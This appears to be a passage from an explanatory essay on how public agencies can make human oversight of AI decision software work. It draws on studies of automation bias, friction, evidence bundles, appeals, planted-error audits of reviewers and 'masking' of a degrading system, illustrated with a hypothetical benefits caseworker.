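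The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who chose without an AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

Even a large difference in grades moved participants' choices only a little, so they were not simply obeying the AI. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the experiment paid them for picking high performers and not for treating applicants fairly. But many real jobs have the same conflict between performance and fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of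 fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to Ruiz's. In mid-2025 they gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food assistance. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The others saw suggestions labelled as a chatbot's, and the researchers set how many were right.

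| Suggestions shown | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average. But on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers must therefore have given up an answer they would have got right alone. They also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for those without one.

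A measure that only makes officials more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Officials need to be able to tell good drafts from bad ones.

### Deciding before the draft appears

Having an official record her own view before she sees the system's is one way to protect what she already knows. The system's draft then cannot shape her first reading of the file, and any disagreement is on record. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision themselves. The Los Angeles results on easy questions suggest why, although Gosciak and colleagues did not test having people decide first.

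Ruiz has no time to form an independent view of every file, but she could spend the 45 minutes on each of two randomly chosen files a day, which would leave a little over ten minutes for each of the other 38. A team of 15 would produce 150 comparisons a week between officials' views and the software's drafts, enough to show where the two tend to disagree. However, an official who has committed herself in writing may become even less willing to accept a correct draft.

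The software could also guide officials without giving them an answer. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. He later linked direct answers to growing reliance and missed errors. An instruction on Ruiz's screen might read "find out who made these deposits and check the file for letters from that person". She would probably have found the letter, but she would also have had to write the decision herself, and the agency would have lost much of the time it bought the software to save.

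### Reasons, missing evidence and deliberate friction

Requiring officials to give reasons for approvals as well as overrides would remove one advantage that signing has over overriding, and would make someone answerable for the check. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* reports on six experiments that traced unchecked AI errors to a lack of accountability for monitoring the output, though the more than 1,300 participants were not officials. Some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but Green lists this as a practice that researchers still need to evaluate.

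Writing forty reasons at two minutes each would take Ruiz 80 minutes, a sixth of her day. She would soon paste "I agree with the draft" into the box. A narrower question would be harder to answer without thinking. If the form had required her to name the document showing that Marsh's deposits were income, she would have found that there was none.

Niu proposes friction of this kind for high-stakes decisions. Before approving, an official would have to wait, and then ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down her reasons. He doubts that private firms will slow themselves down voluntarily, so he suggests requiring it through public procurement rules. There is little direct evidence that it works. A student thesis by Malaguti (2024) found that controlled friction in a text chatbot improved users' perceptions of the system and of how they made decisions, but this doesn't show that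 caseworkers catch more errors. An official could also wait out a compulsory delay without thinking about the case.

Explaining an AI's recommendations can fail to improve people's judgement, or even make it worse. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and another in which showing people how a model worked made them less able to spot its mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had an explanation for every grade, but followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

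A record of what the system left out might be more useful than a justification of its conclusions. Niu wants each important output to come with an "evidence bundle" that lists the material the system used, the items it found but excluded, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard code for the reason for each omission. An auditor could then check whether the system routinely drops a certain kind of evidence.

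As described, though, the bundle would have missed Marsh's letter, because the software never processed the scan. The list also needs an entry for documents on file that the system could not read. This would be easy to produce by comparing the file's contents with the software's log. With an entry such as "one letter, not read", Ruiz would have known exactly where to look.

Niu would also require someone, or the system itself, to argue against every draft, and an official to record which side she accepts. In Marsh's case the counter-argument might have been that regular payments from a relative are often loans. But if 96 of 100 drafts are sound, 96 of the counter-arguments will be arguments for a mistake, and officials will accept some of them. An agency could limit this by asking for a counter-argument only when a decision takes money or liberty from someone.

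### Time, practice and appeals

These measures work only if officials have time to use them. Halving Ruiz's caseload would give her 24 minutes a file, about half the time a full check takes. Checking all forty files fully would need nearly four caseworkers instead of one. The cost of extra staff would be easier to justify if the agency knew which files most needed checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know when to check. Software that failed only on files with scanned documents would be much easier to supervise than software that failed at random, even if both made the same number of errors.

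Rotating officials through unaided work is meant to maintain the skills they need for a full check. Evidence is growing that AI help can weaken people's unaided work, but it comes mostly from students and volunteers. Particle's *Study Finds Brief AI Assistance Lifts Performance Then Undercuts Persistence* summarises three online experiments with about 1,222 people. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it skipped more questions and got fewer right than people who had never had it. This happened within a short session, so it may reflect reduced effort more than lost skill.

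INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a longer study, which followed more than 200 chess students for 12 weeks. One group got AI tips only at moments the platform chose, while another could also ask for them at any time. The article concludes that on-demand help undermines learning. This suggests that an agency should decide in advance which files come without a draft, rather than rely on busy caseworkers to decline the help. If Ruiz spent one day in ten on unaided files at 45 minutes each, she would finish about 371 files in ten days instead of 400, or 7 per cent fewer. Nobody seems to have tested whether one day in ten is enough.

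An appeal brings in the person who knows most about the case. Marsh can say what the deposits were, which rereading the summary would not reveal. Green objects that appeals burden people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. If 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong and a quarter of the people affected appeal, even a perfect tribunal would leave 15 errors uncorrected.

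An appeal also has to reach someone who can change the result. In Australian home care, reviewers probably could not change the level the software calculated if the answers it used were correct. Marsh needs a reviewer who reads the original documents, talks to him, and can restore the money. Leaving his benefit unchanged until the appeal is decided would also protect him, though the agency would fail to recover some money from claimants who lost. And if five appeals in a month depend on scanned letters, someone with the power to change the software needs to be told.

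### Planting known errors

An agency can find out which of these measures work by putting known errors into its reviewers' queue. Green found no policy that required agencies to test human oversight before adopting a system.

Say that Ruiz's agency mixes 60 files with wrong drafts into a run of 3,000, and the reviewers catch 21. Their error-catch rate is 21/60, or 35 per cent. With so few planted files, chance could have moved that figure a good deal, and the usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval gives

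0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60) = 0.35 ± 0.12,

or roughly 23 to 47 per cent. The other 2,940 files do nothing to narrow it. They are there to keep the planted errors rare, because reviewers who met one in every third file would start hunting for them. At 2 per cent, Ruiz would see fewer than one a day. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 350 planted files. The true uncertainty is also somewhat larger if a few reviewers handle most of the planted files, since one careless person could then miss many of them.

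The kind of error matters as much as the number. These results are invented but add up to the same 21:

| Planted error | Files | Caught | Error-catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Wrong rule applied | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Missing document | 20 | 1 | 5% |

If missing documents make up 70 per cent of the software's real errors, wrong rules 20 per cent and bad arithmetic 10 per cent, reviewers catch about 16.5 per cent of real errors, less than half the headline figure. An agency that planted only arithmetic mistakes would get a high catch rate but learn very little about how well its reviewers catch real errors.

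The test must not take money from anyone. The safest planted files are copies of closed cases where independent experts agree on the right answer, with names and details changed. A hidden flag should stop the system from sending a letter, changing a payment or passing data to another agency after a reviewer signs. A small team outside the office should keep the list of planted files and remove them at the end of each day. The agency should cut everyone's target by the number of planted files so real claimants don't wait longer.

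A reviewer who doubts a planted draft may want to phone the claimant. That call is the best way to find the error, so the number should work and a member of the test team should answer as the claimant. The agency should tell staff that testing takes place, without saying when, and should not discipline anyone over a single miss. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful. That is welcome if the tests continue, but a one-off trial would then overstate how well reviewers do in an ordinary month.

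Planted files with sound drafts belong in the queue too. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

The agency can then compare measures. Suppose half the reviewers are shown a list of unread documents and catch 33 of 60 planted errors, while the others catch 21 of 60. The improvement is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 37. A trial of this size can detect a large benefit but would probably miss a modest one. The results would also give officials the feedback that the professionals in Italy and Germany said they lacked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

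### When good reviewers hide a failing system

Better reviewers create a problem of their own. If they quietly correct more errors, the agency's final decisions stay accurate while the software gets worse. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". In his model, if the software is right in a share *a* of cases and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, the share of final decisions that are right is

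a + (1 − a) × c.

If software is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70 per cent of its errors, 90 per cent of final decisions are right. Anyone who judged the software by those decisions would overestimate its accuracy by about 35 per cent.

Here is how that might look in Ruiz's office, per 1,000 drafts:

| | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 80 | 100 |
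| Errors that reviewers correct | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A manager who looks only at final decisions sees a 2 per cent error rate all year. She might reasonably conclude that the system is reliable and raise the caseload. If reviewers then go back to catching half the errors, 50 wrong decisions go out for every 1,000 drafts.

Azevedo also calculates how much review a weak system needs. If the software is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers correct 65 per cent of the errors in the files they check, an agency that wants 80 per cent of decisions to be right must check at least 85 per cent of files, far more than a spot check of one file in ten.

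These results come from theory and simulation, and the formula assumes that reviewers never make a sound draft worse. Masking also requires reviewers who catch a good share of the errors. Staff at the Polish job centres rarely changed a profile, so they could hardly have masked much.

The agency should judge the software on its uncorrected output. It should save each draft as the system wrote it, have independent staff grade a random sample against the full files, and report the drafts' accuracy beside that of final decisions. In the case shown in the table, this check would have shown that the drafts had got worse by June. The override count would have given a warning with less work, since corrections tripled in the same period, although a manager could have misread the increase as staff becoming difficult.

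Somebody then has to act on the figures. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that oversight requires a person with the power to suspend a system. Niu would give a similar power to a unit that is independent of the software's developers and can block a new version before release. He suggests judging the unit's independence by its record, including cases where it delayed or stopped a release. A unit that has never stopped a release may have received only good software, or it may be approving every version it receives. The agency could check by sending it a version with a known fault.
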